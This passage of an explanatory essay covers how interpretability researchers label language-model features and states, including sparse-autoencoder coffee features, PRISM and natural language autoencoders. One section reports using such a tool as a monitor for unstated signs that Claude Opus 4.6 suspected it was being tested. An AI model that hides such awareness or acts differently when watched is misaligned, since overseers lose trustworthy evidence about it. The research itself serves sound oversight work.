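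| Data | 10 filed messages and 200 written for the test, 50 of each kind |
| Errors | 7% misses, 3% false alarms |
| Rejected rivals | "German", "German complaint", "German or complaint" |
| Open rivals | "phrases typical of complaints" |
| Tested effects | Ablation removed the apology from 44 of 50 replies and never changed the language |
| Not tested | Other languages, very long messages, attempts to avoid detection |

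The format is an inference, but it answers recent calls, cited by Barez and colleagues, for interpretability researchers to make claims that others can falsify and reproduce. The label "complaint" alone is hard to falsify, because a defender can always say that a failed case was outside its scope. If the domain and threshold are recorded, a single new batch of English complaints could refute it. The next analyst can also use the open rivals to decide which messages to write, such as complaints that avoid all the usual phrases.

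### Five coffee features

The five coffee features reported in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* are a real case. They belong to an SAE trained on layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B. For each label, the researchers chose ten terms that should fit it especially well, such as "WiFi" and "Urban roast bar" for the café feature. They scaled each feature's activations by its own maximum, rescaled the results within each group of terms, and added them up. Each row is a feature, and each column holds the terms chosen for one label:

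| Feature's label (shortened) | Drinks terms | Mentions terms | Experiences terms | Café terms | Culture terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drinks, particularly wine and coffee | 0.48 | 0 | 1.12 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Mentions of coffee and related terms | 1.89 | 2.02 | 1.45 | 2.50 | 4.16 |
| Coffee and coffee-related experiences | 3.38 | 1.81 | 0.86 | 2.43 | 2.68 |
| Cafés and coffee culture | 2.58 | 1.15 | 1.81 | 4.18 | 3.35 |
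| Coffee and its cultural significance | 0 | 1.69 | 0.33 | 0.96 | 1.09 |

If the labels were good guides, the highest number in each column would be on the diagonal. That is true only of the columns for mentions and cafés. The researchers conclude that nobody can tell the five features apart by their labels, and they suspect that the SAE has split one coffee cluster into several.

That doesn't mean the features should share a label. Because the researchers scaled each feature by its own maximum, two features with the same activation pattern would have identical rows, and no two rows are close to identical. The zeros are stronger evidence. The drinks feature was inactive on all ten mentions terms, while each of the other four features was active on at least one. The culture feature was inactive on all ten drinks terms, and again each of the other four was active on at least one. So each of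 these two features has a different activation set from every other feature in the table.

The test was also stricter than necessary. "Cold brew" was one of the drinks terms, but it fits "mentions of coffee and related terms" just as well, so the mentions feature isn't wrong to activate on it. The terms also had little or no surrounding text, which made the drinks feature less likely to activate. In a separate test, that feature was inactive on "coffee" alone but active on tokens that followed "cup of" or "drank", even in "cup of poison" and "drank poison". It would be better to label the feature "what someone drinks, after 'cup of' or 'drank'" and take it out of the coffee group.

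The other four could share a tag, such as "coffee", to help people find them, while each keeps its own label and record. "Cafés" is a reasonable provisional label for the fourth, which responded more strongly to café terms than any other feature. The labels about experiences and cultural significance have little support, and testing them would require whole sentences that involve one without the other. The mentions feature has the best evidence so far for steering. Adding it changed the favourite drink in the model's output from a margarita to coffee, and subtracting it removed coffee from a sentence about Swedish breakfasts. A monitor for mentions of coffee would work better if it combined all four.

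The feature in the study's title belongs to a different SAE, trained on layer 29. Its automatic label is "references to coffee", but it activates on the token "coff", including in "coffin". Its effects match its activations. Given a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, the model normally continued with "coffin", but it wrote "casket" when the researchers suppressed the feature.

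Two labels fit these results, "coffee or coffin" and "the token 'coff'". Only the second would cover "coffer", provided the model splits that word after "coff", so that would be a good word to test next. "Espresso" would be a further test of the original label. The researchers see such features as a problem for the claim that SAEs extract human concepts, and for this feature they are right. But "the token 'coff'" is still a clear and useful label, and anyone who knew it would expect the feature to activate on "coffin". Two more features, in layers 6 and 19, are also labeled "references to coffee". They differ from the layer 29 feature and from each other in both activations and steering effects, so the label may be wrong for some of the three.

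### Several descriptions for one feature

Sometimes a feature responds to unrelated things, so no single description fits it. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus et al., 2025) proposes giving each feature five descriptions. The method takes 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% of a feature's activations and sorts them into five clusters by similarity of content. A language model then describes each cluster from its 20 strongest excerpts. If the five descriptions are very different, the feature counts as polysemantic.

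One neuron in GPT-2 XL had previously been classed as possibly responding to a single concept. PRISM's descriptions of the neuron's clusters of activating inputs included quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles before nouns.

To score a description, Kopf and colleagues had a language model write texts that fit it, then estimated how often such a text activated the feature more strongly than a control text did. Guessing would give 0.5. For GPT-2 XL neurons, the best of PRISM's five descriptions averaged 0.85, compared with 0.64 for the single labels by Bills and colleagues. This comparison favours PRISM because it has five attempts, and the best of five randomly assigned descriptions still scored 0.65. PRISM's best description beat that random baseline by 0.20, but its average description also scored 0.65, no better than the older single label.

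Results for SAE features were much weaker. The best of five scored 0.57 for GPT-2 small and 0.54 for Gemma. The scoring formula may be partly responsible, because as written it gives no credit for ties, and a sparse feature will often produce a tie by being inactive on both texts.

PRISM's clusters can show that some inputs activate a feature for one reason and some for another, which is a different problem from coextension. If every input in the sample is both German and a complaint, all five clusters will have both properties, and they might differ only in topic, such as parcels, refunds, kettles, invoices and delays. Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that their concepts depend on the text collection they used. PRISM also always produces five clusters, so someone still has to decide whether the five descriptions describe five concepts or one.

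Researchers seldom test labels by changing the feature. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, survey work on automatic labels for neurons, SAE features, attention heads and circuits. They list eleven studies that score a label by how well a language model can predict activations from it and only three that intervene on the feature, and they call for more rigorous causal evaluation. They also note that a high prediction score may reflect the predicting model's skill at spotting patterns, and that the same feature can get a different description from a different prompt or labelling model. Two features with different automatic labels are therefore each worth labelling twice, to see how much the wording varies for a single feature.

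### Turning internal states into text

Some researchers now skip features and translate a model's internal state directly into sentences. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to break networks down into interpretable components. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team now gives more weight to work that could help with safety within about 18 months. The company already bases monitors on tools that turn internal activity into text, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

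Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe one such tool. It consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The first receives an internal state h and writes a text z about it. The second reads only z and tries to rebuild the state. If R(z) is the rebuilt state, training lowers the average of

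‖h − R(z)‖²

The second model used the resulting texts to recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the states. This approach avoids some of the difficulties with features because it has no fixed list of features to merge or split, and the text for a German complaint can mention both the language and the complaint.

Ties are still possible. The loss depends on the text only through R(z), so two texts that lead to the same rebuilt state get the same loss, whatever they mean. "German" and "complaint" probably won't tie, because the second model has often seen each word without the other in ordinary text. But as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge, this objective doesn't require the text to relate to what the state represents. To keep the text readable, they first train both models on descriptions by Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about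 at the end of a passage. Without this stage, some runs drifted into garbled text even as the reconstruction improved, but the researchers accept that Opus's guesses introduce unknown biases. The finished tools also produce false claims. For a passage about Korean historical records, one output named a particular chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims were more often right when they concerned broad themes rather than details, and when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens.

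Coextension also comes up in the main application. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the tool to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested but hadn't written so. The texts mentioned tests more often on evaluations than on ordinary use. But a mention could mean that the model believes it is being tested, that the prompt looks like an exam, or that the conversation is about testing, and these often occur together. In a sample of 50 ordinary coding sessions, the measure flagged two, and in both, people were designing evaluations.

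Rewriting exam questions as everyday requests generally lowered the measure or left it unchanged. That doesn't separate the first two explanations, because the rewriting removes both the exam format and the reason for suspicion. Steering is more informative because it doesn't change the prompt. Steering the model towards awareness of evaluation raised the measure on all six evaluations tested, and steering it the other way lowered the measure. But the researchers derived the steering direction from a prompt containing the statement that the model was being tested, so the direction may represent the topic of testing as well as the belief that a test is under way. A better test would compare real conversations about evaluations with realistic evaluations that never mention testing.

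In another of their cases, the tool worked well as a source of hypotheses. An early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, and the tool's texts suggested that the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker. The message's mention of vodka was another obvious explanation, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They later found faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language.

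The tool also allows a causal test of its wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the text describing a state, changed related words to match, rebuilt a state from each version, and steered the model with the difference between them. About half the time, the model's next line of verse ended in "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit". An analyst could test a text about a customer's message the same way by changing "German" to "English" and checking whether the reply changes language but keeps its apology.

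A simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out concepts with one linear map per layer. Researchers build each map by averaging, over many positions in a sample of text, how small changes in the state affect later computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some positions add enough noise to spoil the average. Their improved version groups similar states, fits a map to each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. The readings therefore depend on the sample, as an activation set does.

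### New words for machine concepts

All these methods describe features or states in existing words, which may not fit. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and machines divide up the world differently, so researchers should coin new words for machine concepts. Their example is a unit that OpenAI reported in 2017 as a "sentiment neuron" because its activation correlated with the sentiment of a text. They would call its concept "sentiment_M", with M for machine, to remind people that it probably differs from the human concept of sentiment in ways nobody has worked out yet. They also trained new words for a language model's prompts without changing the model's other weights, including one that controls the length of its answers and one for the model's own idea of a good answer.

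Hewitt and colleagues answer the objection that existing words are enough because a longer description can express anything a new word can. They reply that long descriptions are cumbersome and hard to combine, as talking about houses without the word "house" would be. Another objection is that larger models will come to share human concepts. Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap to widen instead as machines surpass people, and they cite work in which researchers taught four top grandmasters new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero. Others would prefer an exhaustive map of the network's mechanisms. Hewitt and colleagues respond that biologists have mapped every connection in a small worm's nervous system and still don't understand the worm.

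The first objection is partly right about feature labels. The label "What someone drinks, after 'cup of' or 'drank'" uses only familiar words, and readers can tell from it which inputs to test. A new word for the same feature would be shorter, but people would need that description to learn it. New words seem more useful for concepts that come up often and that people can recognise from examples but struggle to describe, which may be true of the chess concepts.

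A new word doesn't settle what a feature responds to, either. If the company taught its staff "complaint_M" from messages 1 to 5, some might think it meant "German". Defining it as "whatever activates C" would remove the ambiguity, but then nobody could tell whether a new message was a complaint_M without running the network. Researchers would also have to decide whether C and a similar feature in another SAE should share the word, using the same tests as before. Few people would learn a separate word for each of 16,384 features, and by Hewitt and colleagues' own standard, a new word fails if nobody uses it.
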